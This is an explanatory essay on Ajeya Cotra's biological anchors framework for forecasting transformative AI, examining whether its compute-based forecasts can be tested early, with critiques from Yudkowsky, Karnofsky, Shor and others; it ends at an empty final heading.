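# Does the Biological Anchors Framework Make Predictions That Can Be Checked Before Transformative AI Arrives?

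## What does the biological anchors framework forecast, and how?

The biological anchors framework is a method for forecasting when developers will be able to afford to train an artificial intelligence powerful enough to transform the world economy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) uses quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, as guesses at the computation needed to train such a system. She then projects how much computation a rich developer could buy in each year up to 2100. The forecast gives the probability, for each year, that such a developer could afford the required computation.

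Cotra wrote the report as a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker interested in the risks of advanced AI. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review of the report on Astral Codex Ten, the organisation had about $20 billion, and the 169-page document could affect millions of dollars in funding. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) writes that she did most of the work between May 2019, three months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2, and July 2020, a month after GPT-3 came out. She posted the report on the forum LessWrong in September 2020, after an internal review.

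Cotra posted the report as a draft. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she called the specific estimates "very much in flux", warned of possible errors and asked readers not to share the key graphics on social media, since the conclusions did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She had put most of her effort into the structure of the model, and a reader can accept that framework while rejecting her numbers. She published the model as a Python notebook with spreadsheets in which readers could enter their own assumptions, and she included conservative and aggressive forecasts alongside her best guess.

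### The event and the unit

Transformative AI is AI that would have an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution's. Cotra ties this to economic growth, which a transformative model would raise from roughly 3% a year to roughly 30%. If someone had trained such a model in 2020, the world economy would have doubled by about 2024. She describes two kinds of system that could do this. One could replace human workers across a wide range of jobs almost at once. The other would be something like an automated scientist, which could do the hardest parts of research and so bring forward another technology that raises growth.

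A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Cotra estimates that the most compute-intensive training run of 2019 used about 10^23 FLOP. It produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft.

The question of when transformative AI will arrive can't be answered directly in FLOP, so Cotra estimates a proxy, the compute needed to train a single model that would be transformative if widely deployed. She explains this proxy in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about the report. The report calls this amount the compute requirement and first estimates it for 2020, as the compute that would have been enough with that year's architectures and algorithms if researchers had spent roughly two to five years designing the training run and had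 all the data and training environments they needed. Nobody could have afforded such a run in 2020. The requirement falls from this starting point as algorithms improve.

### Six guesses at the requirement

An anchor is a biological quantity used as a guess at the compute requirement. Cotra uses six, and most start from an estimate of the human brain's computing speed. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and each passes a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. Her central estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 FLOP per second.

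The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from an infant to peak productivity, which at 10^15 FLOP per second comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raises the median by a factor of 1,000, to 10^27 FLOP, for two reasons, though she calls the size of this step somewhat arbitrary. First, present models already need far more experience than a person does. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. Second, human-made artefacts tend to cost between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts, according to a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, one of the report's two technical advisers.

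The evolution anchor, at the other extreme, is the computation performed in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra estimates this period at about 10^16 seconds. She assumes that 10^21 creatures were alive at any moment, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which performs about 10^4 FLOP per second. Multiplying these figures gives 10^41 FLOP. She says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other and that more research could easily improve its inputs.

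Between the two medians lie 14 orders of magnitude, and most of Cotra's probability falls in that gap, on the three neural-network anchors. These take only the size of the model from biology and estimate the amount of training from experience with machine learning. A transformative model, on this view, would run on about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the figure for the brain, as an allowance for the cruder architectures of 2020. (A subjective second is the amount of work that takes a human about one second. In reading it comes to about three tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text.) It would have around 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Training compute then follows from a formula:

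Training compute = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the number of FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with model size according to a relationship Cotra estimated from existing systems. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of subjective time a model must run for each training example to learn the task.

A language model's next-word predictions can be scored immediately, so its horizon is about a second or less. For a model that answers customer-service calls, Cotra puts the upper limit at the length of a call, a few minutes. The long horizons are for learning new skills, which she thinks a transformative model would have to do about as efficiently as a person does. She suspects that humans evolved this ability through selection over whole lifetimes. If so, it may take months or years of subjective time to tell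 which of two similar models learns better, and each training example would have to last that long.

With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the values in one of Cotra's worked examples, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^14 training examples for a model of this size. At a horizon of one subjective year, or 3 × 10^7 seconds, the product is about 2 × 10^38 FLOP, close to the report's median of 10^38 for long horizons. At a horizon of 32 seconds, it is 2 × 10^32 FLOP, about twenty times the report's median for short horizons. The product can differ from the median because Cotra draws each term from a wide probability distribution instead of multiplying central values.

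Cotra is most uncertain about the effective horizon, H, and considers anything from one second to several years plausible. Much depends on how far skills learned over short stretches carry over to long ones. In one of her illustrations, a fixed share of the training examples goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks of 32 years. If the share is 80%, the effective horizon is 15 subjective minutes, and if it is 20%, more than four years. Cotra therefore splits the range into three anchors: short (one second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to about a week and a half) and long (above that, up to 32 years). Several things might shorten a horizon that looks long at first. Developers can reward steps that they expect to help later, or train a model on short pieces of reasoning and chain them together, and some habits learned on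 small problems may generalise to large ones.

The genome anchor assumes the same long horizon but a smaller parameter count. Evolution searched over genomes rather than brains, and the human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information. If a transformative model needed about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, it would need far fewer training examples, and the median would fall to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design such an architecture, because it would need over a million times fewer parameters than an ordinary network doing the same amount of computation. She is more sympathetic to a looser reading, in which the size of the genome suggests how small a part of the training has to be long-horizon.

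| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^27 (10^28 after the correction below) | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's computing speed | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's computing speed, information in the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's computing speed | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
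| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's computing speed | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | – | more than any anchor implies | 10% |

### Where the weights come from

The weights are judgements, and Cotra says they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. She started with the anchor that requires the most computation, and put a 90% probability on the computation of evolution, or less, being enough. She estimated that AlphaStar's training run used less computation than evolution used in one second. If developers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have had only the abilities of a tiny jellyfish. Evolution was also an inefficient search, because ecology determined the size of populations and survival was a noisy test of intelligence. She thought a reader could defend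 25% for "none of these" where she put 10%, but she did not see how anyone could defend 50%. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to the framework, describes this 10% as an allowance for the case in which every anchor significantly underestimates the computation required.

Cotra next gave an 80% chance that the compute required by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough. She calls that anchor a "naive default" that is somewhat conservative, since it assumes a brain-sized model, ordinary data requirements and no way to avoid long training examples. The difference between 90% and 80% is the weight of the evolution anchor. The anchors that need less compute each require one of these default assumptions to fail, and she divided the 80% according to how likely she thought each failure was. The medium horizon got the most weight because she expected that techniques for shortening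 the horizon could more easily cut it from months to hours or days, a factor of 100 or 1,000, than cut it by a further factor of 1,000, to seconds or minutes.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, largely because of an argument about markets. The anchor implied that a training run costing between $30 million and $1 billion already had a large chance of producing a transformative model. Many companies could have paid for such a run, but none had done so. Cotra applied the same reasoning to all the anchors. She set the probability of any requirement below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP to zero and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27, with the reduction shrinking to zero at the upper end. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor's distribution and about 10% in the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the other anchors' distributions.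 The lifetime anchor's median rose to 10^28 FLOP.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* puts the span of the anchors' weighted mixture at more than 20 orders of magnitude. In the table, the three anchors with the lowest compute requirements hold 35% of the weight, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%. The median requirement is therefore somewhere near 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about 300 billion times the compute of AlphaStar.

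### From a requirement to a year

Three further forecasts turn the requirement into a date. The first is algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra's best guess is that the requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. The second is the price of computation. She starts from about 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, which she admits is optimistic for that year, and expects the price to halve every 2.5 years until a dollar buys 10^24 FLOP, which she assumes is the physical and economic limit.

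The last is willingness to spend. Cotra's best guess is that the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. After that, it can grow only as fast as GDP, at 3% a year. She bases the limit on a comparison with large national programmes of the past, supposing that a country might devote 1% of GDP to transformative AI for five years and that the whole effort would cost five times as much as the final training run.

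*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that, by her own account, Cotra gave most of her time to the distribution of requirements and relatively little to these three inputs. They matter all the same, because a given requirement becomes affordable in the first year Y for which

requirement × 2^(−(Y − 2020)/h) ≤ spending(Y) × FLOP per dollar(Y)

where h is the halving time, in years, that results from algorithmic progress. The left side is what the training run needs in year Y, and the right side is what the richest developer can buy.

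The table below applies the condition to the medium-horizon anchor, at its median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. It uses Cotra's best guesses for prices and spending and a single halving time of three years for the requirement.

| Year | Requirement (FLOP) | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9 × 10^33 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2035 | 9 × 10^32 | $16 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 1 × 10^29 |
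| 2045 | 9 × 10^31 | $256 billion | 1 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2047 | 6 × 10^31 | $446 billion | 1.8 × 10^20 | 8 × 10^31 |

In 2025, the training run requires more than 20 million times as much compute as is affordable. That ratio falls to about 9,000 in 2035 and to between three and four in 2045. Affordable compute reaches the requirement during 2046, so in the table's terms 2047 is the first year when the run is affordable. By then the run costs nearly 1% of American GDP, and spending is about to reach its limit.

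The same inputs put the median of the lifetime anchor in 2027, the short-horizon anchor in 2036, the long-horizon anchor in 2061 and the evolution anchor in 2074. These dates are simplified because the calculation leaves out the cap that Cotra's model lets users set on the total saving from better algorithms, which would push the later dates back. They still show that large disagreements about the requirement lead to much smaller ones about the date. While all three trends run, the gap between requirement and budget closes by a factor of ten about every three years, so someone who thinks Cotra has the requirement wrong by a factor of 1,000 disagrees with her about the date by only nine years or so. Once spending has reached its limit, each factor of ten takes over four years.

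The trends have a similarly large effect on the forecast. If the requirement halves every two years instead of every three, the medium-horizon run becomes affordable in 2043. Changing the economic assumptions can therefore move the forecast to a different decade, even for a reader who accepts all of Cotra's biological assumptions.

Cotra turns single dates into a forecast by using the whole distribution of requirements to calculate, for each year, the probability that the year's budget can meet the requirement. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, her best guess is about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She later rounded the result to about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and in 2022 she moved the median earlier. The figure for 2100 could not have exceeded 90%, because she gives a 10% probability to none of the anchors holding and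 assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century in that case. The gap of roughly ten points between 90% and her figure comes from requirements within the anchors' range that are still too expensive in 2100.

### Affordable and built

All of these dates are for the year when someone could pay for the training run. Cotra describes her output as a distribution over when the necessary compute "may become affordable", and a working system could arrive before or after that.

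A system could come later than the date when training becomes affordable, because a developer needs more than money for chips. The compute estimate assumes that suitable data and training environments are available, and for long horizons these would be very hard to produce. In one setup Cotra sketches, a population of agents competes and cooperates in rich simulated worlds, in episodes that each last several subjective years. To finish such a run in a reasonable time, the developer would have to run the model far faster than human speed, at thousands of steps per second, and could involve people in only a tiny part of the training. Someone would also have to decide to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one model.

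Transformative AI could also come earlier, because the proxy counts only a single model that has a transformative effect on its own. Cotra allows that people might work around the weaknesses of a less capable model and still get enormous economic value from it. She thought it likely that networks trained on short tasks, with techniques close to those of 2020, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do.

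Most readers, and at times Cotra, treat the two events as one. Her 2022 post gives the old results as probabilities "of transformative AI" by a certain year. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a plain-language summary on Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, is more guarded. Karnofsky writes that readers can "roughly" take the curve as the probability that someone has developed transformative AI by the year in question, and refers them to the report for the nuance. The approximation is reasonable for planning over decades but poor for checking the forecast, because a budget large enough for the run and a model that transforms the economy are different things to look for, and the condition above covers only the budget.

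## What does it say about AI systems that fall short of transformative AI?

It may be decades before anyone can afford the training run, and a transformative model could take longer still. Anyone who wants to check the framework before then has to test it against weaker AI systems, but Cotra's model makes almost no predictions about them. A new system that writes software or passes examinations can therefore astonish people without making the framework any more or less credible.

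### When an observation counts as a test

An observation tests a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes it more or less probable than a rival hypothesis does. The likelihood ratio expresses the difference as a number: how much more probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. It converts the odds someone gave before the observation (the prior odds) into the odds they should give after it (the posterior odds):

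posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader in 2020 gives even odds to Cotra's framework, with its median requirement near 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and a rival view on which 10^28 FLOP would be enough. The reader puts the probability that some AI system will be able to finish a week-long programming project without help by 2026 at 40% if the framework is right and 80% if the rival is right. If such a system appears by then, the likelihood ratio is 40/80, so the odds on the framework fall to 1:2 and its probability drops from 50% to 33%. If none appears, the ratio is 60/20, so the odds rise to 3:1 and the probability rises to 75%.

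The reader's confidence in the framework after each outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome, must average to the starting 50%. The reader gives the system a 60% chance of appearing, and 0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 75% = 50%. An achievement can therefore count against the framework only if its absence would have counted in favour. How impressive the achievement is makes no difference by itself. If the reader had given the system an 80% chance of appearing on both views, the likelihood ratio would have been one, and the system's arrival would not have changed the reader's confidence in the framework.

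The whole calculation depends on the 40%, and Cotra's report contains nothing from which the reader could have worked it out.

### A single end point

Epoch AI's guide presents the framework as a breakdown of how likely transformative AI is by a given year. The model only distinguishes training runs that meet the compute requirement from those that fall short. If the requirement is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, then runs of 10^24 and 10^30 FLOP both fall short, and the model contains no information about what either system could do. Forecasting programming ability would require a function that relates training compute to, for instance, the share of programming problems a system can solve. The framework has no such function for any skill.

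Using the formula for training compute to date a less capable system requires a guess at the model's size, because Cotra estimates size only for a system that matches a whole human brain. The formula does have a term for the effective horizon, which is much shorter for some tasks than for others. Cotra puts the horizon of the customer-service model at a few minutes at most. With a horizon of 300 seconds and a model of the size she assumes for transformative AI, the formula gives about 2 × 10^33 FLOP. But answering calls may not take a model that large. With a hundredth of the parameters and a hundredth of the computation per second, the result is about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, some 4,000 times less. On Cotra's trends for prices, spending and algorithms, that difference corresponds to about eleven years.

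The formula implies that, for models of equal size, a skill that developers can score within seconds takes less compute to train than one whose results take months to show. Someone who accepts the long horizons should therefore expect AI systems to become excellent at short tasks well before they can run a research programme. People who expect transformative AI within a few years also predict excellent performance on short tasks, so observing it provides little evidence for one view over the other.

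Cotra acknowledged the gap in her 2022 update. She had based her method on estimates of brain computation rather than on what existing models could do, so she had been "pretty unsure what the framework would imply for very-near-term progress". She illustrated the difficulty by asking how well a mouse could code if mice had been bred for it over millennia. Nobody can answer this, because a brain's abilities depend on what natural selection favoured as well as on how much the brain computes, and mice have never been selected for programming.

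Cotra wrote that she would probably have deferred to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, on particular near-term achievements. Progress on some benchmarks then turned out faster than forecasters had predicted. The framework had produced no such predictions, but Cotra thought the surprise should still move her somewhat towards earlier dates for transformative AI. She named one exception to the framework's lack of near-term predictions, which was her expectation that meta-learning requiring little compute would not appear.

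### AlphaStar and the honeybee

Cotra's work links compute to ability only by comparing an AI system with an animal whose brain performs about as much computation. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra judged that AlphaStar used about as much compute to run as a honeybee's brain and seemed about equally impressive. She also thought computer-vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks for a similar amount of compute.

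These comparisons helped Cotra estimate how much more computation a machine would use than a brain of the same ability, which is one of the numbers in the framework. She looked at animals with roughly the computing power of existing AI systems, and at Christiano's comparison of natural and human-made designs, and settled on a factor of ten.

Astral Codex Ten responded to the honeybee comparison by asking "Impressive at what?", which is a good objection. A measurement needs a task that both sides can attempt, a scale for scoring it and a procedure that other people can repeat. AlphaStar and a honeybee have no such task in common, since one plays StarCraft and the other forages. If someone ranked AlphaStar with a worm or a cat instead, nobody could show that they were wrong. People making the comparison may also already know the compute figures, which could influence what they judge to be equal.

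Even a careful comparison could not have tested the factor of ten, because Cotra used the comparison to choose that factor. If AlphaStar had seemed to her as capable as a mouse, she could have chosen a smaller factor and kept the rest of the framework.

Holden Karnofsky defended a looser use of such comparisons in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who argued that a brain's computation is no better a guide to AI than the electricity it uses. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Karnofsky lists his conditions for taking power consumption seriously as a yardstick. One is that AI should begin to show insect-like capabilities when it uses about as much power as an insect. He implies that computation already meets the equivalent condition. That claim is vague, but it could have been false. If programs with the computing power of a human brain had been unable to tell a flower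 from a stem, brain computation would have been a useless guide. The comparison can rule out very large mismatches, but it can't distinguish a factor of ten from a factor of a thousand.

### Bees against an image classifier

In December 2020, Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, tried to compare bees and machines on a specific task instead of by impression. She used few-shot image classification, which means sorting new pictures into categories after seeing only one or a few examples of each. She treated it as a rough proxy for the ability to learn new tasks efficiently, though she admitted that the theoretical case for this was not very strong. She chose it mainly because researchers had studied it in both bees and machines.

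The data on bees came from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee entered a maze, passed a sample picture and then saw four more pictures on a far wall, with sugar solution behind the correct one. The pictures fell into four categories: star-shaped flowers, circular flowers, plant stems and landscapes. During three days of training, in which each bee made about 80 rewarded visits, the correct picture was always an exact copy of the sample. The experimenters then used new pictures, so the bees had to find one in the same category as the sample. They chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

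Shor compared the bees with a 2019 neural network by Lee and colleagues, which had been tested on small pictures from a standard collection. It was the least accurate of the models listed for that test, and she chose it because its score was closest to the bees'.

| | Honeybees | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Categories to choose from | 4 | 5 |
| Effective size of the picture | about 20 × 20 pixels | 32 × 32 pixels |
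| Correct answers | about 60% | 72.8% |
| Shor's estimate for a choice of five | about 55% | 72.8% |
| Computation per picture | 2 × 10^10 FLOP | 2 × 10^7 FLOP |

The comparison depends on the last row, and the figure for bees is the least well-supported number in the table. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. Shor assumed that these work like human ones, which gives about 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP per second for the whole brain. She counted only the third of the brain that handles most learning and visual processing, about 4 × 10^9 FLOP per second, and multiplied by five seconds for each choice. The paper on bees doesn't report how long a choice took, and she called her five seconds somewhat arbitrary.

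On these figures, the bees used 1,000 times as much computation as the classifier and got more answers wrong. Shor listed several reasons to think the comparison is unfair to the bees. Lee and colleagues had optimised their network only for this task, while a bee's brain also controls flight, navigation and foraging. The bees had trained only on matching identical pictures, not on classification, and they needed orders of magnitude fewer practice tasks than the network.

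Shor also considered that bees might use only a small part of the relevant brain tissue for the task. Joe Carlsmith, whose study of the human brain for Open Philanthropy supplied her method, had guessed that people use between 0.3% and 10% of the visual cortex to classify images. If the same were true of bees, the gap would shrink from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of between 3 and 100. Shor still put the gap at a factor of ten or more, because the bees were also less accurate.

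She concluded that the evidence broadly supports the framework. A factor of 1,000 is comparable to the uncertainty in estimates of brain computation, which run from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second for the human brain. A much larger gap would have made the approach suspect. But Cotra had assumed that a machine needs ten times as much computation as a brain, while the machine in Shor's comparison needed a thousandth as much, a difference of four orders of magnitude.

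Whether the bee result counts for or against the framework therefore depends on which rival view the framework is compared with. Suppose one rival view is that brains are no guide at all, and the ratio between the animal's computation and the machine's is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 20 orders of magnitude. A result within three orders of magnitude of equality then has a probability of about 30%. If a supporter of the framework would have given it 80%, the likelihood ratio is about 2.7 in the framework's favour. These percentages are only illustrative. Another rival view is that brains are a guide, but a machine needs far less computation than Cotra assumed. Compared with that view, the same result counts against the framework and favours an earlier date for transformative AI.

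When Shor put the factor of 1,000 into Cotra's model and changed nothing else, the median moved from about 2050 to about 2035. She advised readers to move it only to about 2045. Rohin Shah, summarizing Shor's post in his Alignment Newsletter, also thought the comparison was biased towards the machine. He made what he called a wild guess that a transformative model would need 20 times less compute than a human brain, which also gave a date of about 2045.

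The choice of task matters more than any of these corrections. Shor notes that people use a few quadrillion times (more than 10^15) as much computation as a desktop computer to add two numbers. For bees sorting pictures, the brain's disadvantage is about 10^3. Programming and scientific research could fall almost anywhere on this scale. *Estimating brain equivalent compute from image recognition*, a post on LessWrong, similarly compares people with image-recognition software that performs about as well as human raters. According to the post, this method gives no sharp bounds and can't show whether other algorithms would do the same work with much less computation.

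### What can be observed early

Some parts of the framework don't depend on any link between compute and ability. Of these, the forecasts of spending, prices and algorithmic progress are the easiest to check. An error in any of them changes the forecast date but is little evidence about the anchors, since a critic who thinks biology is irrelevant could have made the same forecast of spending. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, credits Cotra's report with predicting the AI boom. To the extent that the boom consists of larger budgets and training runs, it confirms the economic half of the model.

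Large training runs also provide evidence about the compute requirement itself, because Cotra's distribution places some probability on amounts of compute that developers reach long before the median. If someone trains a model with one of those amounts, allowing for better algorithms since 2020, and the economy carries on much as before, the probability she placed on a requirement that low has to move to higher values. Cotra made a similar adjustment in 2020, when she ruled out every requirement below the compute used to train AlphaStar. How much an observer can learn from a training run depends on how much probability the distribution placed below the run's compute.

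Cotra's assumptions about training come closest to a forecast of what weaker systems can do. She gave an 80% chance that 2020 techniques, with a very large but not astronomical amount of compute and data, would be enough for transformative AI. If models had stopped improving with scale soon after 2020, she would have had to lower that figure. Weaker systems can also provide evidence about the effective horizon. If long horizons are necessary, a model trained mostly on short tasks should have trouble with projects that last for weeks, even if it does well on questions that take a minute. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by several orders of magnitude, so this evidence could greatly change the estimated compute requirement even if Cotra's estimate of the brain's computing speed is right.

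## Is it fair to say that the framework cannot be tested until the end?

It is partly fair to say this. The framework's central quantity is the compute that would have been enough to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody will observe that quantity, because any developer who can afford such a training run will use newer algorithms. The assumptions around it are easier to check. Several critics who thought the forecast worthless made claims about those assumptions that events could confirm or contradict.

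The demand for early predictions comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue in which he writes every part, including a character called OpenPhil who defends Cotra's report. He argues to OpenPhil that a model solid enough to produce a date like 2050 should also produce "nearer-term bold predictions". OpenPhil answers that giving a wide probability distribution does not take great skill at timing, and that Yudkowsky must have a median of his own. Yudkowsky admits that his behaviour implies one, but says that people should treat such probabilities as intuitions and not expect them to be very good.

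OpenPhil is right that someone can give a wide range of dates for an event without knowing what will happen before it. But that person still needs reasons for choosing the range, and Yudkowsky's main argument is that Cotra's reasons have nothing to do with how anyone will build AI.

### Computation and electricity

Yudkowsky begins with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 put the brain's computing speed at 10^13 operations per second. Moravec expected strong AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, and no such AI appeared. In the dialogue, Moravec defends his date by saying that even an error of a factor of 1,000 would move it by only ten years. Cotra's dates are insensitive to errors in the anchors for the same reason. This insensitivity did not make up for Moravec's omission of the computation needed for training.

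According to Yudkowsky, when transformative AI arrives depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know, and how much compute an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. The brain shows what evolution needed, and evolution worked very differently from an engineer. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. People know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that the comparison is useless. Comparing their computation seems more reasonable, he argues, only because people know so little about how brains use computation.

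Karnofsky's reply, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, sets two conditions for using power consumption as a measure, in addition to the one about insects. AI would have to get systematically better as it used more power, and no better measure could be available. He thinks computation meets these conditions and power does not, since more power helps mainly by allowing more computation. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, gave historical support for this in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. The compute used in AI has grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour by only a few, and on plausible breakdowns of past progress, hardware growth explains more of the improvement than labour growth.

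This is good evidence that compute is worth forecasting, but much weaker evidence for Cotra's anchors. AI could improve steadily with compute even if transformative AI needed a million times more compute than the estimate for the brain, or a million times less. Testing that estimate requires comparing machines with animals, as Yudkowsky does in the part of his dialogue set in 1988. He tells Moravec that if engineers could match evolution with equal computing power, the supercomputers of the day should have been better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. Shor later made the same kind of comparison between bees and an image classifier, and the classifier did better with less computation.

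Yudkowsky also treats the history of such forecasts as a test that the method has already failed. Moravec counted the computation needed to run a brain, someone else counted that of evolution, and Cotra counted that needed to train a network. Each thought the previous forecaster had chosen the wrong quantity. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers that Moravec did well for someone forecasting a technology decades ahead without a plan for building it. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, and by that estimate Moravec's guess of 2010 to 2020 was closer than the common intuition that AI was nowhere near. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Karnofsky did, so he should have been more impressed. But how well Moravec did depends on when transformative AI arrives, so his record can't settle the argument before then.

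A related charge is that Cotra's date reflects a habit among forecasters. Platt's law, a half-joking generalisation by Charles Platt, holds that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. Astral Codex Ten reports that Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts, which implied that a forecast from 2020 should be more than thirty years out. When he dropped every prediction beyond 2100, the median forecast was 25 years out. Such a habit might explain why a date sounds reasonable to forecasters, but it is not evidence about the compute requirement.

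### Running the method on the past

A method for forecasting distant events can still be tested on past data. Yudkowsky tried this with Cotra's estimate that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every two to three years. If that rate had always held, researchers using only 2017 techniques should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice its compute. With only 2006 techniques, they should have been able to build a professional-level Go program using 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players. He thought both claims absurd. In 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, so extra compute would not have helped them much.

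The best replies came from the comments on his essay. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm improves with more compute within a certain range, that returns fall steeply above it, and that new algorithms mostly extend the range. Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship with a modern one. By his figures, an entrant could have won in 1995 with about 50 times less compute by using modern algorithms, or while spending well over 1,000 times less by using modern hardware. But he added that the old algorithms can hardly reach the 2015 standard, however much compute they use.

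A 50-fold saving over about twenty years means the requirement halved about every three and a half years, somewhat slower than the two to three years Yudkowsky was testing. This gives Cotra's estimate rough support, but only for reaching a standard that old programs had already met. Yudkowsky's examples, like transformative AI, involve standards that old programs had not met. If the methods of 2020 stop improving before they reach transformative AI, the 2020 compute requirement has no finite value. Cotra allowed for this by assigning a 10% probability to "none of these", so the dispute is over whether 10% is enough.

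A comment on Cotra's 2022 update proposed a more formal check, a hold-out test, in which a modeller sets aside some of the data and tests the model on it. The modeller would build the framework from what people knew in 2018 and see how well it predicted 2020. Those two years included AlphaStar, GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the modeller could see whether the method accurately forecast the largest training runs, the price of chips and the gains from better algorithms. The modeller could also check part of the formula for training compute by using 2018 systems to estimate how the number of training examples grows with model size, then seeing whether the estimate held for GPT-3, which was far larger.

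We would learn almost nothing about the anchors from this exercise. Suppose the 2018 version gave transformative AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2020. When it failed to arrive, the evidence would favour a sceptic who gave it no chance by a likelihood ratio of only 100 to 99. The modeller would also know how 2020 turned out. Yudkowsky suspects that people who fit a model to the past choose the trends that worked, although many other trends would have seemed just as reasonable at the time. A rule that set every input from documents published before 2019 would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the people who wrote the rule would also know the outcome.

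A longer gap would also allow a test of Platt's law. If the method reflects a real constraint, a version built in 2000 should also give a date near 2050, while Platt's law predicts 2030. Yudkowsky's OpenPhil character claims that the report shows something like this for earlier years. But Karnofsky doubts that such estimates would have made much sense in 1990, when people had too little information to produce them. The three neural-network anchors depend on experience with machine learning that nobody had then. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he concedes that the method has little history behind it, unlike climate modelling, which many experts have worked on for decades.

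### How much of the result is Moore's law?

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's result amounts mostly to an assumption that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computation, will continue. To show this, Nostalgebraist changed only the model's total improvement in computation per dollar.

| Total improvement in computation per dollar | Chance of transformative AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
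| None | 34% |
| 864 times | 52% |
| 86,400 times | 66% |
| 8.6 million times (roughly Cotra's assumption) | 78% |

More than half of the 78% therefore depends on cheaper computation. The remaining 34% comes from larger budgets and better algorithms.

Another blogger misread these figures, taking 34% as the probability after a 144-fold improvement. On that reading, a further sixfold improvement added 18 points, which would be very odd for a model of this kind. Cotra's husband, who disclosed that he might be biased, pointed out on LessWrong that 34% is the probability with no improvement, and the blogger corrected the post. The 18 points therefore come from almost three orders of magnitude of improvement, and the next four orders add 26 points, as one would expect from a model that spreads its probability over about 20 orders of magnitude.

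The reply also disputed the importance of Moore's law. Physics limits how cheap computation can get, and ordinary extrapolation gives a rough minimum for the improvement to expect. Within those limits, the assumed improvement has little effect on the probability of transformative AI in the next ten or twenty years. According to the reply, the forecast depends more on the wide range of possible training horizons.

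If Nostalgebraist is right, the framework is easier to test than its critics claim, because anyone can follow the price of chips. But cheaper chips would confirm Moore's law without testing the framework's biological assumptions. The check is also slow, because at the rate Cotra projects, chip prices keep falling until the late 2070s and should have fallen by only about a factor of five by 2026.

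### Too wide to be wrong?

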